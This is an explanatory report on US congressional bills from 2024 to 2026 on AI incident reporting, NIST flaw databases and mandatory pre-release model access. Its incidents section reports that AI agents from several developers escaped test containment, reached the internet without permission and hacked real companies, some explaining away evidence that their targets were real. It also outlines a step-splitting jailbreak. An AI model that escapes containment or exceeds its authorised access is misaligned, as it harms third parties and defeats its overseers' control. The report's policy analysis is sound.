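# US Federal Bills for AI Security Planning, Incident Reporting and Model Evaluation Without Shutdown Powers, 2024–2026

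## What these bills do and what they leave out

Since 2024, members of the United States Congress have introduced many bills that direct federal agencies to prepare for dangerous events involving artificial intelligence. Some order an agency to write a threat plan. Others would set up a database of AI incidents, a board to investigate them, or a government programme for testing new models. These measures help officials find out that an AI emergency is coming or has begun, and some provide early access to models, but none gives anyone the power to order a shutdown. A handful of private companies control the computers that run the most capable models, so an official who knows that one of those models is doing damage still needs either the company's consent or a legal power to make it switch the model off.

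### Three terms

A *planning bill* directs agencies to plan for, record, investigate or test for AI dangers without giving them the power to stop a model. One such bill would have the National Security Agency write a playbook for protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage. The playbook would set out threats, weak points and steps for detection, response and recovery.

*Halt authority* is an official's legal power to order a developer to stop, slow, restrict or withdraw an AI model. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the Department of Homeland Security that power, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

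A *condition on release* is a requirement that a developer must meet before offering a model. It can delay the release even if no official orders a halt. One of Senator Mark Warner's bills sets such a condition by requiring developers to give the government access to a model before the public can use it.

A condition on release applies only when a company wants to offer a model to others, so it doesn't cover a model that the developer never means to release. Developers first test their newest frontier models, the most capable of their time, internally. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect these internal models to be more capable than the public ones in most cases, and say they may run with fewer safeguards. Authority to halt a model could cover internal use if Congress wrote it that way.

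### What the agencies can compel today

The bills assign much of the work to five existing bodies, none of which has a general power to order a private developer to stop running a model.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards. Federal agencies must follow its computer-security standards, but private firms only have to if another law or a contract requires it. NIST has no general power to inspect or fine anyone, and its guidance on managing AI risk is voluntary.

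Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models by agreement with their developers. According to OpenAI's account, reproduced in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent during one such collaboration, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI could not have ordered OpenAI to accept the test or fix the weaknesses. It also doesn't fully control what it tells the public. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that in June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, after more than 40 of them, while a new executive order moved evaluation towards a classified process.

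The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has some compulsory powers. It can issue binding security directives to civilian federal agencies, and it can subpoena internet providers to identify the owner of a vulnerable system in critical infrastructure, such as a water utility. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 also directs CISA to write a rule requiring infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. That duty falls on the organisation that suffers the attack, and a developer does not acquire it merely because its model carried out the attack.

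The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence agency, sets security requirements for the government's classified and military networks. Its AI Security Center, which opened in 2023, works to protect AI systems and studies attacks on them. The center can advise private developers, but the NSA cannot set binding security rules for their networks.

The Energy Department runs national laboratories with supercomputers and nuclear-weapons expertise, which makes it a natural candidate for testing dangerous models. The Federal Power Act lets the department order power plants to run in an electricity emergency, but no comparable statute covers AI models. Senator Josh Hawley, who wants the department to run a formal testing programme, told Roll Call in September 2026 that he thought the administration was already doing some of this testing informally.

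Criminal law offers another route, though a narrow one. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes hacking, but it requires a specific intent to enter a computer without authorisation, as Johnson (2026) points out in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. In many of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, no human had told the agent to break in. A prosecution would also come after the damage. President Donald Trump, however, wrote in September 2026 that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

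### From introduction to signature

After a member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, it goes to a committee that deals with the subject. Most bills get no further. If the committee approves a bill, it reports it to the full chamber, where the majority's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, a contested bill usually needs 60 of the 100 votes to get to a final vote. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it. Sponsors often try to speed this up by attaching their text to a large bill that Congress is expected to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation act. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and their sponsors have to start again. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar took an AI bill through committee in the previous Congress, and Roll Call reported in September 2026 that they were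 still working on its successor. The 119th Congress began on 3 January 2025 and ends at noon on 3 January 2027, so a bill still pending on 5 December 2026 had about four weeks left.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, but neither company knew this at first.

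The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Hugging Face detected and stopped it. On 16 July, the company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire intrusion. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and could not say which model was behind it.

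OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, in an environment that should have had no open internet access. An internal security alert came on 19 July. The next day OpenAI's investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly took responsibility. A week later it added that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, reported that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, some six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what these warning signs meant. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent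 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) listed matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

The government first learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew of its own part, and then from OpenAI's public announcement. Two days after that announcement, the White House was monitoring the incident, according to Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. They relied on OpenAI's own posts and press reports for the facts of the attack. Congress was still asking the company basic questions in September, when Hawley sent it 16 with a deadline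 of 1 October, according to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

OpenAI's admission prompted its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had identified three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

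On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet while the models were told they were in a simulation. After closer study it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A federal incident database that relied only on the July account would have missed the fourth case and recorded an explanation that the company revised six weeks later.

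Other disclosures followed. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would provide a full retrospective. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. According to a news report that Willison (2026) excerpted on his weblog, Irregular, the contractor running Google's test, was also involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and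 Meta. A shared record of incidents might have revealed that connection sooner.

No federal rule required any of these companies to disclose what happened, and Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, state that developers have no federal duty to report on internal models or on incidents involving them. California, New York and Illinois do require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in counts as one. Three of the four categories in those laws depend on actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Each part of that definition is open to dispute in this case. Even if a report had been compulsory, it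 would have needed to include little more than the date and a short summary.

The companies also stopped the agents and tests themselves. Hugging Face removed the agents from its own systems. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on 19 July and later deactivated the model mainly responsible, and Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on the day its review found the first suspicious records. The power to order a halt would have been of little use during the attack, because until 20 July nobody knew which developer to order. It could have mattered afterwards if OpenAI had wanted to continue against official advice. A condition on release would not have applied to the main model, since OpenAI never intended to release it. An outsider's best chance to prevent the attack was to act on the warning signs of late May, which would have required both a duty to report such signs and an agency able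 to interpret them.

### Groundwork or substitute

The incidents increased demand for federal action but did not settle what form it should take. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a Senate letter to Meta that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced a caucus on AI safety (Smalley, 2026). At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations and new rules from January. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know first where existing laws fall short.

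Planning bills may prepare the way for emergency powers by giving agencies the definitions, records and trained staff that a shutdown order would need. Representative Lori Trahan has taken a similar view of her own bill, which would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, saying that it should "just be the start". Planning bills may instead take the place of emergency powers, by letting Congress show that it has acted while it puts off the harder question of whether to grant them.

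If planning bills are groundwork for stricter regulation, we would expect their sponsors to return with stronger versions, agencies to be instructed to report which powers they lack, and some of the same members to back halt authority. If the bills are substitutes for stricter regulation, we would expect them to stay voluntary from one Congress to the next, or to reach the floor only in exchange for limits on other regulation. Trahan's bill is hard to classify because it would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

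## Voluntary reporting of AI flaws: the Ross bills of 2024 and 2026

The mildest planning bills deal only with record-keeping. Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, has twice proposed that NIST collect reports of weaknesses in AI systems from anyone willing to send them. Her first bill expired in January 2025 without a vote of the full House. Her second, which is broader, cleared committee in June 2026 but had not reached the House floor by mid-September.

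### The 2024 bill and the National Vulnerability Database

Ross started from the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's existing public catalogue of security weaknesses in software and hardware. Each weakness has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and NIST's analysts "enrich" the entry by adding details such as a severity score and a list of the products that contain the weakness. A hospital's security team can look up the software it uses, see which weaknesses are worst and fix those first.

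This works because an ordinary software weakness belongs to a particular version of a product and usually behaves the same way each time. AI models fit this pattern badly. The same prompt may get past a chatbot's safeguards on one attempt and fail on the next, and the developer may change the model without giving it a new version number. There is often no faulty line of code to repair, so the developer has to retrain the model or add a filter, and neither is certain to work. The usual severity scale is also a poor fit because it measures whether an attacker can read a computer system's data, alter it or take the system offline, so a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent would score zero.

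Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-sponsored the 2024 bill, told colleagues that AI systems "tend to be not only less deterministic but also less understood" (CyberScoop, *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database*, 2024). ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, urged Congress to pass the bill, arguing that AI-specific weaknesses differ from cybersecurity weaknesses and that nobody was systematically tracking the AI-specific ones.

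Ross, Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced H.R. 9720, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), on 20 September 2024. It would have directed NIST to identify which features of AI weaknesses make the existing database unsuitable, and to develop separate procedures for handling such weaknesses. NIST would then have updated the database to include AI weaknesses as far as practicable. The bill would also have required a study of whether to track "substantial" AI incidents, with a report to Congress within three years. Its closing clause ruled out any new enforcement authority for NIST.

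Both main duties were "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress usually creates a programme in one law and funds it in another, so NIST would have had to act only if the money arrived. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) put the cost at only $3 million over 2025–2029, enough for three employees, and found that the bill imposed no mandate on private companies. But NIST was already short of money for its existing database. In February 2024 it had temporarily stopped enriching entries, which the programme's manager blamed on budget cuts, flat staffing and a growing workload. Ross acknowledged the "significant funding and scaling challenges" and said that committee members were looking for ways to get NIST the money.

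The House Science Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 25 September 2024, five days after its introduction. The only recorded doubts were about its wording. Representative Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, supported the bill but wanted Congress to define terms such as "substantial artificial intelligence security incident" itself. A few months earlier, the Supreme Court had ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and Posey did not want to let officials decide the law's scope. He also wanted to keep standards organisations from China and other adversaries out of the consultations.

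The bill had industry support, including from the software trade association SIIA, and Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis had introduced a companion in the Senate. Obernolte promised to fight for time on the House floor later that year, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024), but the bill never got it. The committee vote is the last action in CongressDocket's timeline for the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, which expired with the 118th Congress on 3 January 2025.

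### What NIST would do under the 2026 bill

Ross tried again on 18 June 2026 with H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Beyer joined her again, and Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican, replaced Obernolte as the Republican co-sponsor. A week later the committee replaced the bill's text with Ross's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (House Science Committee, 2026).

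Under the substitute, NIST, in consultation with CISA, would first try to bring together companies, academics, nonprofit groups and other agencies to agree on definitions of nine terms, including "vulnerabilities", "failure modes", "misuse" and "catastrophes". Without shared definitions, one developer may log as misuse what another logs as a failure, so their records cannot be combined.

The same group would then draw up classification schemes that separate security flaws, such as a trick that makes a model leak confidential files, from safety flaws, such as a medical chatbot's tendency to recommend dangerous doses. The group would also write the criteria that a report must meet before the database can include it.

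NIST would also support measures of a flaw's severity, so that developers can decide what to repair first. It would also support faster ways to detect flaws, standard report forms (including automated ones) and norms on when to make a flaw public.

All this feeds into a national database of AI flaws. NIST could build a new database or adapt an existing one, and it could have a university or research institution run it. The substitute sets no deadline for opening the database.

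The substitute treats incidents separately and more cautiously. NIST would convene a similar group to "consider the development of a process" for tracking them, and the group would assess whether the effort is useful and worth its cost. Even if the group favours an incident database, the substitute would not require NIST to open one.

The bill's only deadline is for NIST to report to Congress within three years of enactment. If the president had signed the bill on the day the committee approved it, NIST would have had until June 2029. The report must describe the database and recommend ways for companies, researchers and public bodies to share information voluntarily. Members who meant the programme as groundwork for stronger law would also want to know whether voluntary reporting is failing and which legal powers NIST lacks, but the bill does not require the report to cover either.

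The substitute omits two clauses from the 2024 bill. One made NIST's duties subject to appropriations, but the substitute provides no money, so NIST could still spend only what Congress appropriates. The other stated that NIST gains no enforcement authority, and removing it changes little because nothing else in the text grants any. The substitute also weakens NIST's duty to bring together the interested parties from "shall convene" to "shall seek to convene", so NIST could fulfill it even if the leading developers stayed away. Posey's complaint about undefined terms applies with more force to the substitute, which leaves nine terms for NIST and the parties it convenes to define.

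### A flaw needs neither malice nor harm

The substitute defines only one important term, AI flaw. It means "conditions or behaviors" that "allow" an AI system's use to breach a policy, whether "explicit" or "implicit", on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw is "not dependent on the presence of malicious intent or related harm".

"Conditions or behaviors" covers the setting as well as the model. A test machine with an unintended internet connection is a condition, and a model's readiness to use that connection is a behavior. "Allow" means that the violation need only be possible. An "explicit" policy might be a developer's published rule that its chatbot will not help with break-ins. An "implicit" policy is an unwritten expectation, for example that an agent asked to tidy a folder will not delete the company's backups. Under the last part of the definition, a flaw does not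 require a culprit or a victim.

The 2024 bill was narrower. It defined an AI *security vulnerability* as a weakness that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger, which covered accidents as well as attacks, but only where security was at stake. A model that encourages a suicidal user would have a flaw under the 2026 definition even if it had no security weakness.

The definition does not specify whose policy counts. If it is the developer's, a company with few written rules has fewer explicit policies for its model to violate, and rivals with stricter rules may have more flaws recorded in the database. Including implicit policies helps, but someone must then decide which unwritten expectations count. NIST would have to settle both questions in its criteria for inclusion.

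A flaw is a condition, while an incident is an event. A *security incident* raises the risk that someone will steal from, manipulate or subvert an AI system, and a *safety incident* raises the risk that the system's operation will endanger life, health, property or the environment. In the Hugging Face attack, the break-in was an incident, while the gap that let OpenAI's agents out of their test environment and the agents' readiness to use it were flaws. Both flaws existed by late May, when an OpenAI team saw the first warning signs. Under H.R. 9333, OpenAI could have reported what the team saw immediately, before Hugging Face suffered any harm. The attack itself might not have entered a federal record, because NIST would still have been considering whether to track incidents.

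### One report from discovery to database

Suppose a developer's rules forbid its chatbot to help anyone break into a water utility's control systems. A university researcher finds that the chatbot refuses a direct request but complies in 7 of 20 attempts when the user splits the request into small steps and presents them as a maintenance exercise. The researcher has no bad intentions and has not tried to access any water utility's systems.

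The finding is an AI flaw because a behaviour of the model allows the violation of an explicit safety policy. The researcher fills in NIST's standard form. The substitute lists no fields for that form, but the definitions, taxonomies and severity measures suggest that it would include the model and test date, the rule that the model broke, an outline of the method, the success rate, a class and a severity rating. The class could be security, because the researcher manipulated the model, or safety, because the danger is to people who drink the water. NIST would have to specify in its taxonomy which label applies or allow both.

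The database's operator then checks the report against the inclusion criteria. NIST's disclosure norms would guide whether to publish the method at once, which would also inform attackers, or tell the developer first. Once the entry is public, other developers can try the same method on their own models, and a utility considering buying the chatbot can learn of the weakness.

The substitute does not require the developer to repair the flaw, reply to the researcher, warn its customers or explain why it disagrees. NIST cannot set the developer a deadline or order it to withdraw the model. The bill also gives the researcher no special protection against a lawsuit or a suspended account, and it does not promise confidentiality to a company that reports a flaw of its own. If a criminal later uses the flaw against a real utility, the event becomes an incident, and the entry in the flaw database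 will show that the weakness was already public knowledge.

### The committee vote and what followed

The committee approved H.R. 9333 on 25 June 2026 by 29 votes to 0, according to the House Science Committee's markup record. Members adopted Ross's substitute by voice vote. Some accounts give the vote on the bill as 35–0, a result the committee recorded for other bills in the same session, including H.R. 9334, a workforce bill listed directly after Ross's. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* agrees on the outcome but gives no count.

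Ross's second bill did not get a quick floor vote despite the unanimous committee vote. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The House then recessed until after the November midterm elections, according to McDaniel (2026) in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*. The bill will expire, as Ross's first did, unless it becomes law before this Congress ends.

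### Would anyone report the worst cases?

A voluntary database is likely to miss the most important events. A developer gains little by reporting a flaw that could drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit, and it stands to lose more when the flaw is more serious. Outsiders can report flaws that developers don't, but only in systems they can access. The university researcher in the example could test a public chatbot, but nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed what its agents were doing on internal machines in May.

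The sponsors have not answered this objection in their published case for the bill. In *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, published by the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, Hurd says the bill creates a practical framework for dealing with vulnerabilities "before they can be exploited", and Beyer says central reporting would allow "timely and coordinated action". Both argue for collecting reports of flaws early, but neither explains why a company would report a dangerous flaw it could keep secret.

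People report software weaknesses in great numbers when a standard format and a public catalogue exist, which is a better defence of the voluntary approach than the one the sponsors give. CVE submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its models without a federal order, although only after OpenAI's admission.

A voluntary scheme can also define what to report broadly. A law that punishes companies for failing to report must specify fairly exactly what they have to report, and companies will press for a high threshold. The state laws on critical safety incidents mostly require actual harm, so they may not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Ross's definition would easily cover the flaws behind the break-in, but OpenAI would have been free not to report them. On the day the committee approved her bill, another House member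 introduced one that would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

The government can also attach duties to a voluntary record later. CISA keeps a list, by CVE number, of software weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting, and in 2021 it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix them by set deadlines. CISA could do the same with entries in an AI flaw database, at least for the agencies' own systems. A duty on developers would need a new law. Ross's proposal grew between 2024 and 2026 to cover safety as well as security, but reporting has so far stayed voluntary. By the test set out earlier, the proposal therefore looks more like a substitute for stricter regulation than a first step towards it.

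### NIST's backlog and budget

Even a well-used database needs people to read the reports, and NIST's recent record at this is poor. The Commerce Department's inspector general issued *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* on 26 May 2026. The database's backlog of unprocessed entries had grown from about 13,000 in 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*.

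Bad planning was part of the cause. NIST relies on contractors to enrich entries, and it had two years' notice that it would need a new one. It still left the programme without adequate staff until late November 2024, as Help Net Security reports in *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*. CISA did not renew its funding that year, and the NIST division in charge was slow to ask for replacement funds.

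The other cause was the growing volume of submissions. In 2025 NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but it received 48,171. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same period of 2025. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, admitted at a conference in April that "this is just something we can't keep up with," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). A Cisco engineer forecast about 70,000 new entries in 2026, without accounting for the new AI models that find weaknesses by themselves.

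Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritised weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit and those in software that is especially critical or used by the federal government. It still lists the rest but does not schedule them for analysis. It decided to move all backlogged entries published before March 2026 into the same unscheduled category, and will consider analysing them only as resources allow. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter had already supplied one. H.R. 9333 would have NIST help devise severity measures for AI flaws, which are harder to score. AI flaws could also arrive in large numbers, because a researcher can use one model to generate thousands of prompts that defeat another. In June 2026 ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* urged NIST to modernise the existing system, coordinate better with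 other agencies and regain the trust of security professionals.

The substitute authorises no funds for this work. The 2024 estimate of $3 million was for updating an existing catalogue, and a new national database would presumably cost more. NIST could give the work to CAISI, its AI testing centre, but CAISI's budget is small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law, which the committee approved alongside Ross's, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet tell how much CAISI would need.

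## Senator Warner's bills: from a voluntary database to required access before release

In May 2024, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a broader Senate counterpart to Ross's 2024 bill. Like Ross's bill, it made participation voluntary for companies. In 2026, after Congress had enacted one part of that Senate bill, Warner introduced another without Tillis. It would fine a developer at least $100,000 a day for releasing a frontier model without first giving the NSA access to it.

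### The Secure AI Act of 2024

S. 4230, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), would have changed how two agencies track weaknesses in AI systems. NIST would have had much the same task as under Ross's bill, but with 180 days to start work. CISA would have had to make matching changes to the CVE numbering programme.

Warner and Tillis went further on incidents than Ross, whose bill ordered only a study. Their bill would have given NIST, working with CISA, one year to open a public database of AI security and safety incidents. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics could have reported incidents voluntarily, and NIST could have added others from public sources. Sen. Mark Warner's office said in *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024) that the database would also record "near miss"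 events.

The bill would also have written the NSA's AI Security Center into law and given it a research test-bed, a secure computing environment where outside researchers could study AI models at a subsidised price. Researchers would have needed a company's consent to work on its proprietary models there, and the NSA director could have offered contractual incentives to obtain that consent.

IBM, the technology trade association ITI and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group for stricter AI safety law, endorsed the bill. Such different groups could agree because the bill would have cost companies almost nothing. IBM praised it for building on "existing voluntary mechanisms" and urged Congress to fund them. A House bill with the same name, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (H.R. 9737; U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), followed on 20 September 2024, the day Ross introduced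 her first bill. It went to four committees. Both versions expired in January 2025.

### What Congress enacted

Congress did write the AI Security Center into law in December 2024, when it passed the annual defence authorisation act, which included the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025. Section 6504, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, ordered the NSA director to establish the center within 90 days, although the agency had already opened it in 2023.

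The section requires the center to write guidance on defending against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for extracting information about an AI system or learning how to manipulate it in order to subvert it. The center must also promote the secure adoption of AI among defense contractors and the managers of the government's national security systems. The director can add other functions. Congress left out the test-bed, the provisions on access to companies' models and an instruction to coordinate with NIST's AI testing center, now CAISI.

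The NSA director may close the center from December 2027, but must send the intelligence committees a report explaining why at least six months beforehand. Under Warner's 2026 bill, the center would receive every new frontier model, but the bill leaves the director's power to close it unchanged.

### Access 21 days before release

Warner, by then the Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, introduced S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 21 July 2026. That same day, OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, but Warner's prepared speech, published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026), does not mention it. Warner cited the example of social media, which Congress had left alone until the damage was obvious. He also cited his experience overseeing the intelligence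 agencies, whose worst failures, he said, often came when officials recognised a threat but did not act until after a crisis.

The Senate text's central requirement is that any provider of a frontier model give the AI Security Center access to the model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. Access includes the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and the software needed to operate the model. The bill drops the 2024 bill's requirement of company consent.

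Testers who have the weights can do things an ordinary customer can't, such as retraining the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then measuring what it can do. They would need to test modified versions because the bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The weights are also the developer's most valuable property, since anyone who copies them can run the model. The bill calls for a secure test environment but sets no standard for protecting the weights there. It also does not make clear whether the provider must hand over a copy or may let testers work on the provider's machines.

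The bill makes access mandatory, but it does not order the NSA to test every model it receives. Warner's office nevertheless describes the bill as mandatory testing, and so did Axios in Curi's *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that release would not depend on the NSA finishing its tests. The bill also provides no way to settle a disagreement over the results. The provider may release the model once the 21 days have passed.

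The waiting period could still help other people prepare. Operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that supply their software, could use the test-bed to find out how a new model affects their systems. A power company could discover which of its weaknesses the model can exploit and repair them before criminals get access to the model. Independent researchers could use the test-bed too, although the NSA could limit what they publish to protect classified or proprietary information. The bill authorises no money for this. It directs the NSA to draw on resources provided under a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

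After testing, the NSA director must share "relevant guidance" to inform "voluntary vendor actions", so the provider can ignore it. The guidance is limited to security threats to the model and foreign actors' use of the model to hack critical infrastructure, develop weapons or conduct surveillance. A finding that a model tends to escape its test environment without being instructed to does not clearly fall under either subject.

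### Who decides which models count

The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do. Some other AI laws use the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure but a poorer guide to danger as smaller models improve. Applying Warner's definition requires tests, which a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would design.

The Commerce Secretary would set up the board within NIST no later than 90 days after enactment, and it would hold its first meeting within 120 days. NIST, the Commerce Secretary, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some who work for AI companies. Members would need security clearances and could not vote on matters that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers.

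The board would develop a process for determining which capabilities make a model dangerous enough to count. It would also recommend good practice on cybersecurity, risks from developers' staff and how much developers should spend on safety research. It could not approve or reject a model, and *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026) calls it an advisory committee.

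The access duty would apply from the day of enactment, but the board has no deadline for producing its evaluations. For at least the first few months, each company would have to judge for itself whether its model was covered. King & Spalding advises developers to be ready to document how they reached that judgement.

NIST would also have 90 days to open a registry of frontier models available to the public. A provider would have to register a model before release, though it could contest this requirement. It could also use the registry to attest that it had submitted the model to the test-bed. Officials would learn little from the registry about models that companies use only internally, and the daily fine would not apply to a failure to register.

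### Seven days to withdraw

If NIST's director determines that a provider has put a frontier model on the market without giving the required access, the director must notify the Attorney General. Before starting an enforcement action, the Attorney General must warn the provider and allow it seven calendar days to "cure", or correct, the violation. To cure it, the provider must show that it has both withdrawn the model from interstate and foreign commerce and given the NSA access.

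A provider that refuses access faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance". The bill sets no maximum and no criteria for exceeding the minimum. At the minimum rate, a full year of fines would total $36.5 million, which a leading developer could afford. Because the fine runs until the provider has the guidance, a provider that gave access late would owe more if the NSA took longer to send the guidance. A provider that gave access on time would owe nothing, even if the NSA had sent no guidance by the release date.

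A letter from the Attorney General would give the provider a choice between withdrawing the model and risking a fine. The bill does not expressly let the Attorney General order a withdrawal or ask a court to order one. A court might find that power in the general instruction that the Attorney General "shall enforce this section", and the clause would then come much closer to halt authority. Even without that power, a cure could look like a halt to the public, since a model on sale one week could be withdrawn the next because of the letter. The Attorney General would not have to show that the model was dangerous.

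Even on that reading, the power would be narrow. It would not apply to a provider that had given access on time, however dangerous its model. A provider that withdrew its model from commerce could still run it on its own computers. A company that had published its model's weights could not recall the downloaded copies, and the bill does not explain how such a company could cure a violation. The clause is therefore better understood as a penalty for failing to meet a condition on release. King & Spalding describes the arrangement as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

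### A release without access

Suppose Congress had passed the bill and a company put a new frontier model on sale on 1 March 2027. The company should have given the AI Security Center access by 8 February, but it skipped this step to launch before a competitor. On 8 March, NIST's director determines that the company has violated the access duty and notifies the Attorney General. The company receives the Attorney General's warning on 10 March and has until 17 March to cure the violation.

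If the company withdraws the model and gives the NSA access on 17 March, it has cured the violation. The bill does not specify how long the model must stay off the market. Putting it back on sale would presumably count as a new introduction into commerce and require another 21 days, so the earliest return date would be 7 April. The bill also leaves open whether the company would owe a fine for the days the model was on sale, although a right to cure would be worth little if the company still owed one.

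Now suppose the company keeps selling the model. It gives the NSA access on 18 March, and the NSA sends its guidance on 20 April. The model has been available without guidance for 50 days, from 1 March to 19 April, so the minimum fine is $5 million. The daily charge stops once the guidance arrives, even if the company follows none of it. A company that expected to earn more than $5 million from an early launch might choose to pay the fine, unless it feared one well above the minimum.

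The competitor gives access on 8 February, as the bill requires. By 26 February the testers have found that its model can take over a water utility's control systems, and the NSA recommends stronger safeguards. The competitor releases the model unchanged on 1 March. It owes nothing, and the bill gives the Attorney General no grounds to demand that it withdraw the model.

### Incidents, software flaws and supply chains

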